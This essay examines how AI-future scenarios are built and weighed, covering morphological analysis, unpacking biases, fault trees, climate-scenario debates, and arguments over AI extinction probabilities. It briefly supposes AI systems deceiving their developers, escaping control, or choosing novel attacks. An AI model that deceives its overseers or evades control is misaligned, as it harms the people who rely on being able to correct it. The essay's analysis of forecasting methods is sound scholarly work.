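
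### From 25 factors to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations has published an unusually full account of how it made its scenarios, so readers can see how much each step contributed. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which is either true or false. They combined these in every possible way, discarded some combinations, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. The counts in the table treat all 25 original factors as true or false, and apply only the four rules the Centre describes for discarding combinations.

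| Step | Combinations before | Combinations after | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 9 of 25 factors | 33,554,432 | 512 | Judgment about which factors matter and overlap least |
| Strike out pairs and triplets | 512 | 210 | Some logic, but mostly judgment |
| Group the rest | 210 | About 10 | Judgment about which differences matter to policymakers |

Choosing the factors requires judgment before any combinations are listed, and this choice shortens the list far more than any other step. Writing out the 512 combinations is the only purely mechanical step.

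The Centre dropped some factors, such as a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan, because they mainly influence others on the list. It dropped other factors, such as job losses, because they mainly result from those on the list. This sensibly avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. But a looming American recession and an invasion of Taiwan both appear in the finished stories, so the writers must have put them back by hand.

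The Centre also struck out some combinations for reasons other than logic. It excluded the case in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to choose workshop topics, but a reader who treats the finished set as a fair sample of possible futures may conclude that releasing such models nearly always leads to disaster, a judgment the Centre did not make. The Centre also dropped futures in which nobody has solved the problem of aligning very capable AI but AI has not sped up its own development, because it considered misalignment less of a concern there.

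Another rule excludes an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already speed up AI research at least threefold. The Centre thinks governments would probably not make AI a national security priority before then. This is a forecast about politicians, who might start a race sooner because they fear what a rival will soon be able to do.

The remaining rule comes closest to removing a contradiction. It excludes futures that have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These can't both be true if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, the best American developer is behind, which literally counts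 as "less than 1 year ahead". The rule therefore excludes every future in which a Chinese company is the clear front-runner and there is no agreement. The Centre may not have noticed this, because its explanation of the rule describes the narrow lead as at least a year, the opposite of its own definition.

The finished set in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios with two endings each. In "The Plateau", for instance, a shortage of good training data slows progress, and in 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the result disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap and useful AI spreads through everyday life. If the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, someone removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

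The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Outside experts responding to the drafts suggested that it might settle into a long stand-off, so the writers gave the scenario both endings. They also updated the ending of their fastest scenario after Chinese companies released competitive open models. Both changes probably improved the set, but neither came from searching the 512 combinations.

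The Centre chose morphological analysis partly because it handles more than two dimensions, yet Özcan and colleagues describe the main differences between their scenarios with two, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. The scenarios also share some premises. In every one, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, so none covers a world in which it stops growing immediately.

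The Centre for Future Generations doesn't claim to have found every possible future. It calls its approach pragmatic and acknowledges that others might judge plausibility differently. It also published its rules, so outsiders can find fault with them. A workshop that wrote ten stories from intuition would have made similar choices without recording them.

### Listing the ways something could happen

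Even a well-chosen list can distort its readers' estimates. People usually give a higher probability to "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death due to an accident", although both describe the same thing. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this effect, called unpacking, by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves.

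In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. For a possibility H and its alternative A,

judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the bus will be late" has a support of 1 and "the bus will be on time" has a support of 4. The judged probability of a late bus is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. Now someone unpacks lateness into a breakdown, heavy traffic, a sick driver and any other cause, and its support rises to 2. The judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent, although nothing about the bus or the traffic has changed. If the same person also unpacks the ways the bus could be on time, raising the support for punctuality to 6, the judged probability of a late bus falls to 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent.

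A possible explanation is that people take the listing of a cause as a hint that it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Everybody knew the digit was arbitrary, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

A list of cases, like the added details behind the conjunction fallacy, can remind people of something they had forgotten and correct an estimate that was too low. Unpacking an event into cases is clearly a mistake only when the estimates conflict, for example when someone's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent.

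Experience doesn't prevent the effect. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first went through the possibilities inside it. A search leader influenced this way might move a team away from the right place. Someone who has just read a long list of ways AI could escape control, with no comparable list of ways people might stop it, is in a similar position.

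### What people miss when a branch disappears

A list can also lower people's estimates of whatever it omits. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. This one covered why a car might not start. The participants included students and experienced garage mechanics, and some of them saw a version with branches removed. That version still had a branch for all other problems, so anyone who noticed the gap could have moved the missing causes there.

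When branches were removed from the diagram, people mostly failed to raise their estimate for "other problems" by enough. Even the mechanics raised it by only half as much as they should have, and people without their training did much worse. Suppose people who see the full diagram blame the ignition or the starter for 40 per cent of failures and "other problems" for 10 per cent. Without the ignition and starter branches, their estimate for "other problems" should rise to 50 per cent. A mechanic who makes half the adjustment stops at 30 per cent. The remaining 20 percentage points go to the causes still on the page, such as the battery, which then seem more likely than they are.

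Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, but adding detail to some or all of the branches made little difference. This suggests that critics of long lists should worry more about how an author divides the possibilities than about how fully the author describes each one.

The number of categories can influence estimates even when nothing is missing. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this "partition dependence" in 2005. When people are unsure, they tend to start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting share for "everything else" is 25 per cent when the list has three named causes, but 12.5 per cent when it has seven. If the four extra causes account for only 2 per cent of cases, the estimate for "everything else" should fall from 25 to 23 per cent, but people tend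 to lower it further, towards 12.5.

The Centre's ten endings can have the same effect. A reader who divides belief equally among them gives 10 per cent to the ending in which the big training run disappoints. If the Centre had instead written separate endings for a slowdown caused by scarce data, a financial crash and strict regulation, the reader would give those three endings out of twelve a total of 25 per cent, despite having no new evidence.

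### Experts who work through scenarios

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through possible futures for countries they knew about, such as Quebec seceding from Canada. As the experts considered each future in detail, they judged more of them likely. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1, so at least one of those probabilities had to be too high.

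The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea. But hedgehogs could dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their idea, while foxes could see how almost any scenario might happen. Open-minded readers of AI scenarios may be at a similar disadvantage.

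Adding up the probabilities reveals the problem, but rescaling them to total 100 per cent doesn't fully fix it. If an expert gives three mutually exclusive outcomes 60, 50 and 40 per cent, dividing each by 1.5 produces 40, 33 and 27 per cent. If the expert imagined the first outcome in far more detail than the others, its share will probably still be too high.

Scenario exercises can still be useful if people learn about this danger. In its first year, the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a large forecasting tournament, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training, or no training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees, and warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar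 events had happened and to average several estimates. Both kinds improved accuracy, but probability training helped more.

This doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because his experts worked through scenarios without the kind of warning the volunteers received. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from imagining futures and how much from the warning. But a forecaster with time for only one of the two courses should take the one on probability.

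### Exhaustive listing by machine

Software can at least search more stories than people can in a workshop. Abdelwahed and colleagues built their program, Polyscene, to find every outcome its rules allow within a set number of events. It doesn't rank the outcomes, so a familiar kind of war gets no more weight than a strange one.

An analyst has to supply a lot first. For their study of six countries, the researchers wrote 65 types of action, such as making a threat or imposing sanctions, and specified when each could happen and what it would change. They chose to distinguish outcomes by which pairs of countries were at war. They gave the countries motives and added rules, one of which allows the most violent actions only after earlier pressure between the same two countries. A script then calculated how friendly or hostile each pair was on 1 January 2021, mostly from a week of news reports.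 The researchers had set its thresholds using well-known cases from 2020.

With at most five events per story, the program put five of the 15 pairs at war. For each of these wars, the table shows the story in which it is the only war. The program's three other outcomes each contain two of these wars.

| War | The program's story | Did it happen by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 |
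| Iran and the United States | Iran masses forces and strikes | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia makes demands, Ukraine asks Iran for help and threatens Russia, then Russia masses forces and attacks | Yes, from February 2022 |
| Iran and Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes, then masses forces against the United States | No |
| Russia and the United States | Russia imposes sanctions, the United States asks Iran for help, Russia threatens, then the United States masses forces and strikes | No |

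The program had five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war, including all three pairs that did. Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three only about once in 45 tries. A fairer comparison is with the simple rule that hostile or tense countries might fight. The program's own data classed three pairs as hostile and four as tense on the first day, and all three wars came from those seven. The rule would therefore have found the same wars, with four false alarms where the program had two.

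The researchers also designed the program years after most of these events. They used sources from before 2021 for the starting position, but they knew about the invasion of Ukraine when they chose which actions to model. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. Their definition of war also makes a match easier. For the outcomes, they counted any exchange in which each side struck the other's forces or territory, but for the starting position they required at least 280 reported uses of force by each side in a week.

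The program was more accurate about which wars would happen than about how they would start. In its story about the United States, for example, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. All three wars were under way at once for three days that month, and no outcome in the set contains that combination. A limit of seven events adds three outcomes, but each has only two wars. The model's only actors were six countries, so it could not have produced Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 under any limit.

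The researchers' second study, on shipping routes, shows more clearly how omissions arise. For a European manufacturer that receives parts through the Suez Canal, the program found three outcomes, which differ in whether the canal is closed and whether ships divert. These included the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stoppages a few weeks later, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. The rules allowed a factory to stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeded the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven still gave only three outcomes.

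For the Panama Canal, the program correctly included a diversion, but it had ships avoiding a blockage by sailing round South America. In reality, a drought restricted the canal, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. The model contained no railway, so more searching could not have found this diversion. As Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge, an event that the analyst hasn't modelled never appears, however often it really happens.

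### Adding "none of these"

A list of cases can be complete only relative to the factors and rules used to generate it. Nine true-or-false factors have exactly 512 combinations, but a tenth factor might also matter. Polyscene returns every outcome that its rules allow in five events, but those rules may leave out a development such as a railway.

Comparing lists from separate teams can reveal some of the gaps. The Centre's original 25 factors include a public backlash against AI and a widespread belief that AI is conscious, and neither is a separate factor in Kilian and colleagues' list of 14. But a comparison can't reveal what both teams overlooked, and teams that read the same books and consult the same experts tend to overlook the same things.

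Adding a branch labelled "none of these" makes any list logically complete, since the future must be either on the list or off it. It also keeps readers from dividing all of the probability among the listed futures. If the Centre's ten endings had an eleventh for everything else, a reader would at least have to decide how likely it was.

The fault-tree experiment shows that people given such a branch still assign it too little probability. One precaution is to ask people, before and after they see the list, how likely it is to miss what happens. If their estimate drops sharply, they should be able to name the cases that reassured them. A record of how often similar lists had missed the outcome would be a better guide. Across the four shipping routes that Abdelwahed and colleagues studied, five outcomes occurred, and the program had listed four of them. Five cases are far too few to estimate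 a rate, especially as the researchers had used one of the four to set their thresholds, but planners could collect such records with little effort.

Planners cannot write a detailed plan for a case they have not listed, but they can keep some money, staff and time uncommitted and prefer measures that would help in many emergencies. For example, spare hospital capacity, which was lacking in the Dark Winter exercise, would be useful in an epidemic that no planner had listed. Planners can also decide in advance which observations would show that events no longer match any listed case, such as a factory closing when every case assumes it is running.

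The branch for unnamed cases can grow too large to be useful, as the "other" categories did in Kaufman's first estimate for cryonics. When most of the probability lies outside the named cases, the planner should look for missing factors before adding more combinations of the existing ones.

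## Whether each branch should carry a probability

Nobody can judge how likely "none of these" is without some idea of how likely the listed branches are, yet scenario planners usually decline to assign them probabilities.

### Why planners leave the numbers out

Planners ask whether a branch could happen, whether its parts fit together, and whether it matters to the decision. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), a review of scenario use in climate science, energy and insurance, adds that the branches should differ clearly from one another and challenge the usual view. A very unlikely branch can meet all these conditions.

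They also explain why a probability may be hard to give. A set of branches rarely covers every possible future, so its probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. An energy scenario may specify electricity prices for every year to 2050, and the real prices will almost certainly differ. People who use the scenarios can also influence which one happens. When a government asks how likely high emissions are, it is partly asking about its own future policy. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest this is one reason the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up, attaches no probabilities to its emissions scenarios.

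Another reason, according to Montgomery and Nelson, is that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. American officials had warnings before 11 September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they thought the plot highly unlikely. A planner who has to work out a branch's consequences, whatever its probability, can't dismiss it so easily. But Montgomery and Nelson also warn that a frightening scenario leads people to confuse what could happen with what probably will. A branch without a probability gives these readers nothing to correct that mistake.

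People still judge how likely scenarios are when the probabilities are left out. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network, said the company applied no probabilities to its energy scenarios and added, "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible." A reader can easily take this to mean equally likely. With four scenarios, that would give each a probability of 25 per cent, even though nobody had estimated that figure.

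National Grid also recommended choosing between plans by "least worst regret", a method it said did not depend on probabilities. A plan's regret in a given branch is its cost minus the cost of the plan that would have been best there. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across the branches and chooses the plan for which this is smallest. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for £10 million or repair an old bank for £2 million, and a severe flood would do £30 million of damage without the wall.

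| Plan | Total cost without a severe flood | Total cost with one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | £10 million | £10 million | £8 million |
| Repair the bank | £2 million | £32 million | £22 million |

This method selects the wall whether the chance of a severe flood is 50 per cent or one in a million. But repairing the bank costs less on average unless that chance is above 8 ÷ 30, or about 27 per cent. Wheatcroft and colleagues think the case for the method is weak. They point out that a planner who leaves out a branch for being too unlikely has already made an assumption about probability. In this example, leaving out the severe flood would change the choice from the wall to the bank.

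### Ranges instead of storylines

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith made a more serious objection in a 2008 paper, which Morgan restates in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (2010). They argued that detailed storylines without probabilities tend to make people overconfident and narrow the range of futures they consider. Each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. Morgan was troubled by a forecasting handbook's list of the advantages of scenarios for practitioners. According to the list, scenarios can make clients expect an event, accept a forecast and commit themselves to the actions described.

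Morgan and Keith drew on experiments like those on the conjunction fallacy and fault trees, and on the poor record of long-range energy forecasts. None of this evidence comes from a direct comparison of planners who had probabilities with planners who did not. Tetlock's experts also made a different mistake when they worked through scenarios, which was to judge too many futures likely. Storylines can therefore distort people's estimates in either direction, and the experiments support a general warning about distortion more than the specific claim that people will consider too few futures.

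Morgan accepts the planners' point that when a quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, the probability of any one exact path is zero. He proposes attaching probabilities to intervals instead. For example, a forecaster can give the probability that the price of electricity in 2040 will be between two amounts, but can't usefully give the probability of an exact price.

Morgan and Keith propose starting instead with what the decision requires. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 came with long social and economic storylines, but Morgan says that most climate modellers needed only plausible paths for emissions. An analyst who knows which quantity matters can list all the developments that might make it high or low, put the list through repeated criticism, and then set upper and lower bounds.

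Vanessa Schweizer, a former student of Morgan's, did this for American electricity demand in 2050. In her high case, the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year for 40 years and becomes 3.7 times as large. In her low case, it grows by 1.8 per cent a year and roughly doubles. The electricity used per dollar of output falls each year by 2.5 watt-hours in the high case and 4.5 in the low one. If that figure starts at about 300 watt-hours, total demand in 2050 is about 2.4 times its original level in the high case and 0.8 times in the low one. She then roughly estimated how much electric cars, air conditioning, desalination, industrial heating and greater efficiency could add to or subtract from demand.

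This produces a range without a story about who governs the country in 2040. But the bounds still depend on someone's judgment of what is possible. Schweizer's high growth rate is the average since 1949, so her upper bound would not cover the much faster growth some people expect from transformative AI. A reader who sees only the two bounds also can't tell whether the chance of going outside them is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

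Morgan also recommends using simpler analysis for later periods. He would trust a detailed model of the world economy for perhaps a decade or two, then use order-of-magnitude estimates, and finally just bounds. *AI 2027* does almost the reverse. It covers 2025 and 2026 in a few broad periods and 2027 month by month, although its authors consider the part after 2026 much less well grounded.

### The climate precedent

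Climate scientists argued over this question long before writers on AI did. The IPCC expressed "no preference" among its 2000 scenarios, although the climatologist Stephen Schneider had urged the authors to include subjective probabilities. In a 2001 article in *Nature*, which Morgan quotes, he wrote that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected effects were, and would otherwise have to work out the implied probabilities for themselves.

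Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that emissions depend on human choices, so scientists can't assign them probabilities the way they do for repeatable measurements. They also feared that experts' probability estimates would hide the uncertainty.

Schneider was right that users would supply their own probabilities. The highest scenario in the IPCC's next set was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it reaches in 2100. It assumes no new policies to reduce emissions. As Wheatcroft and colleagues describe it, the world's population grows, technology develops slowly, people rely heavily on fossil fuels, and greenhouse gas emissions triple from their present level. RCP8.5 had no probability attached, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated its results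 as what would happen without stronger action.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020, arguing that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and was becoming less likely as clean energy got cheaper. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it. That is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that later separate can start close together, like the two curves that METR's early measurements could not distinguish. Researchers could still properly use RCP8.5 without a probability to study how the climate responds, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model.

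The highest emissions in the newest scenario set, prepared for the CMIP7 round of climate modelling, are lower than in the previous set. Its designers judged the emissions in RCP8.5's direct successor implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They still include a high scenario so that modellers can study severe warming.

The emissions they dropped are physically possible, so "implausible" must mean something like "too unlikely to include". A reader can't tell whether that means a probability of 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The change also came more than a decade after RCP8.5 first appeared. If RCP8.5 had carried even a rough probability range, revised every few years, users would have had an earlier warning, though some might have ignored it.

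### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Writers on AI, by contrast, publish many probabilities, and some critics want governments to disregard them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom, and that nobody can justify these numbers. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity or for private decisions.

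Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike the Earth from thousands of small impacts and a physical model. Forecasters of extinction caused by AI have no record of similar cases and no comparable model of AI progress and politics. They rely on personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran in late 2022. The middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, with a median of 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

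The two authors also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show who is right about very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives less than 1 per cent. They calculate how many forecasts it would take for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than the second. The answer is about a hundred million if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and about a trillion if it is the squared error.

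These figures apply only if the two forecasters answer different questions, because luck then outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough with either score. That is still far more than one person could make, so the practical point holds. But overestimates of rare events are detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Software could make that many forecasts, although success on them would still be indirect evidence about extinction.

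They then give reasons to expect overestimates. For example, people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. They leave out reasons to expect underestimates because they think those who call for restrictions have the burden of proof.

One reader commented below the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a prediction about something that has never happened. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

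Another reader pointed out that AI lacks a natural baseline. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. It seems better to conclude only that forecasters should state what policy they are assuming when they give a probability, as in "2 per cent if governments add no new safety rules".

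Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended numerical forecasts in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued that a word like "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one that people interpret very differently. Her example is the site's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The probability rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while published commentary was contradictory. But the question was due to resolve within about a year, and the evidence changed from week to week. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for similar reasons, so the example does little to support a figure for extinction by 2100.

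The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) repeats that the probabilities lack a foundation and recommends policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its key assumptions are wrong. Examples include early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But it also recommends cautiously pursuing measures, such as the open release of AI models, that would help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government can't sensibly weigh that trade-off without some idea of how likely superintelligent AI is.

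The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) announces another essay by the two authors, published in May 2026. According to a summary by Downes, who disagrees with the essay, one of its objections to extraordinary interventions is that they restrict activity because of anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. That is partly a view about when governments may limit freedom, so a more reliable probability would not by itself change the mind of someone who holds it.

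### Asking what would change the forecast

Forecasters can learn something from an unreliable long-term probability by asking which earlier events would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for this called a conditional tree.

The organisers choose a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and ask experts which events in the next few years would most change their view of it. They turn each suggestion into a question with a clear answer and a deadline. Forecasters then give three numbers: the probability of the event, the probability of the outcome if the event happens, and the probability of the outcome if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the outcome at 2 per cent and the event at 10 per cent. She would raise the 2 per cent to 11 if the event happened and lower it to 1 if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because

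0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02

On average, learning the answer would move her forecast by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. Another event might have a 50 per cent chance of happening but move her forecast only to 2.3 or 1.7 per cent, an average change of 0.3 points, so the first event is much more worth watching. The organisers keep the most informative questions and can build the tree by repeating the process for each possible answer.

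In a 2024 test, the Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions. It found that the questions resolving in 2030 were on average about nine times as informative about the risk of extinction as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. But only eight superforecasters supplied the estimates for this comparison, which measured how much they expected to change their minds. People may respond differently to a real surprise than to an imagined one, as Yudkowsky noted about staged arguments.

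The consistency check is useful even without a full tree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given the attack a 1 per cent chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second had expected the attack and barely changes their estimate.

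The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times his original estimate. Either that estimate was too low or his estimate after the attack should be no higher than one in 10,000. An inconsistency like this is easy to find once people write their numbers down, and it would have stayed hidden if both had called the risk "low" or "high".

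A tree also allows a partial test before 2100. If the cyberattack doesn't happen by its deadline, the person who thought it 80 per cent likely has done worse on that question than the person who gave it 1 per cent. Nobody can test the link from the attack to the final catastrophe in the same way, so a forecaster with an excellent record on the early questions may still be badly wrong about the outcome.

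### Separating the storyteller from the underwriter

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and an independent group should estimate how likely and how costly they are. They divide catastrophes into three classes: those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to move events from the unimagined class into the imagined one before they happen.

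They take their example from American terrorism insurance, where a government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It releases radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres across the city. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, lost business and medical costs for workers in the affected area. No such attack has happened, so they have no record of past losses to use.

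In the proposal of Carpenter and colleagues, each round has six steps.

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who acts, what they do and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
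4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed catastrophes.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story and begins again.

The agency continues as long as a further round is worth more than it costs. In the model, the expected annual loss is the sum of each type of catastrophe's frequency multiplied by its average cost. If the underwriters expect an event once in 500 years and think it would cost £50 billion, it adds £100 million a year. An analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise is assumed to notice only a fraction of such risks. If the fraction is 20 per cent, her estimate is £80 million a year lower than theirs.

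Carpenter and colleagues derive this advantage mathematically and have not tested it. It depends heavily on their measuring the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true loss. If the true figure is £10 million a year, her £20 million is much closer than the underwriters' £100 million. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero, but they also consider a case in which anxious underwriters exaggerate a risk, and conclude that an analyst who ignores the exercise may then do better.

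Separating the two groups is meant to prevent this. A person who has spent weeks imagining a disaster may come to believe in it, so it makes sense for someone else to estimate its probability. But underwriters still have to read the story, and the Istanbul experiment suggests that reading it may be enough to raise their estimates. As a precaution, half the underwriters could estimate the probability of the general type of event before reading a story. The agency could then see how much the story had raised the estimates.

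The insurance example also leaves out the hardest part of the proposal, because insurers would estimate only losses, not probabilities. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, even if the chance of some radioactive attack on an American city is not. Underwriters would have to decide which class of attacks the Atlanta story represents before they could give a useful probability. If the agency later wrote a similar story about Chicago, they would also have to avoid counting the same risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues do not settle which details of a story an underwriter needs.

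They acknowledge other limits. The basic model treats disasters as independent, although one can trigger another. Publishing the stories could help malicious people, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose an attack that nobody has described. The combined estimate also excludes disasters that nobody has imagined yet, so a low figure, even after many rounds, does not show that the total risk is low.

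### What "below 1 per cent" supplies

If a branch has no probability, a reader who has to act on it must supply one, often without noticing, for example by treating all the branches as equally likely. Suppose a set has ten endings, each labelled "below 1 per cent". The total would be less than 10 per cent, so the reader would know that there is a more than 90 per cent chance that none of the ten happens.

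A rough range is often enough for a decision. The town choosing between a wall and a bank only needs to know whether the chance of a severe flood is above or below 27 per cent. Once it knows the chance is below 1 per cent, it doesn't need to know whether it is 0.3 or 0.7 per cent. Morgan gives a similar example of a port operator about to build piers two metres above the water. The operator hardly cares whether the best estimate of sea-level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 metres, but would want to know that several experts see more than a 5 per cent chance of the sea making the piers useless.

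For extreme losses, "below 1 per cent" is too vague. It covers both 0.9 per cent and one in a billion, which would justify very different amounts of spending on prevention. The author needs to add a lower limit, as in "between one in 1,000 and one in 100", which also makes it harder for readers to round the risk down to zero. When experts disagree as widely as they did in the 2022 tournament, Morgan advises showing their estimates side by side. An average would hide the fact that one expert's figure justifies an expensive precaution and another's does not.

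The range also has to apply to something broader than the exact story. A forecaster can reasonably give a probability range for a claim like "A foreign government steals a leading AI company's model weights by 2030, if security rules stay as they are," which also makes clear which policy the estimate assumes. Anyone who uses an exercise like Dark Winter to argue that one danger deserves more money than another, and not just to test a plan, needs at least a rough probability for both dangers.

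## What detailed scenarios have got right and wrong

Defenders of detailed scenarios argue that the detail makes an author's mistakes easier to find. An author who writes down what happens each year may notice that two of her beliefs conflict. Readers can later check her account against events, and she can ask anyone who rejects it which step they think fails. A few AI scenarios are now old enough to check.

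### Detail as an aid to criticism

Kokotajlo said in an interview on jasmi.news that writing scenarios gave him two ideas that would not otherwise have occurred to him. The first came from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026, which he published in 2021 after working on it roughly half-time for two months. Going year by year made him ask what would happen once everybody talked to chatbots. He supposed that people would ask chatbots about their feelings and opinions, that companies might train them to give dull, approved answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. The second came from a later, unpublished scenario, where he noticed that once one AI company pulls ahead, its rivals gain a reason to call for safety rules.

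These examples show that the exercise gave him ideas, but not that the ideas were right. He also thinks that one reason few experts write scenarios is that nobody can criticise them later for views they never wrote down.

The AI Futures Project wants people who propose AI policies to test them against a concrete scenario, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. For example, someone might propose that companies must stop training an AI once it shows signs of deceiving them. In *AI 2027*, such signs come to light late in 2027, during a race with China. The proposer would have to say who decides whether the signs are serious, who can overrule the company, and why the American government would accept a delay that China might not match. Many people could support the proposal while expecting different answers.

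In the discussion of this idea, a member of the project suggested also checking whether a plan works only if some major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. That would count against the plan, although the proposer may have good reasons to expect the actor to behave that way. One reader pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs as evidence that leaders don't reliably follow their country's interests. Another thought that many AI policy scenarios fail because nobody in them has the authority to pause development, verify compliance or enforce the rules.

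A policy that works in one scenario can fail in another. For instance, a rule that relies on one company being far ahead is of little use if four companies are level.

Critics can point out flaws in a scenario without writing a rival one. For example, titotal could criticise the team's growth curve without offering another date for superhuman coders. But a critic who says that an event won't happen, or is very unlikely, has also made a forecast, and the scenario's author can fairly ask for the reasons.

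### How to score a story

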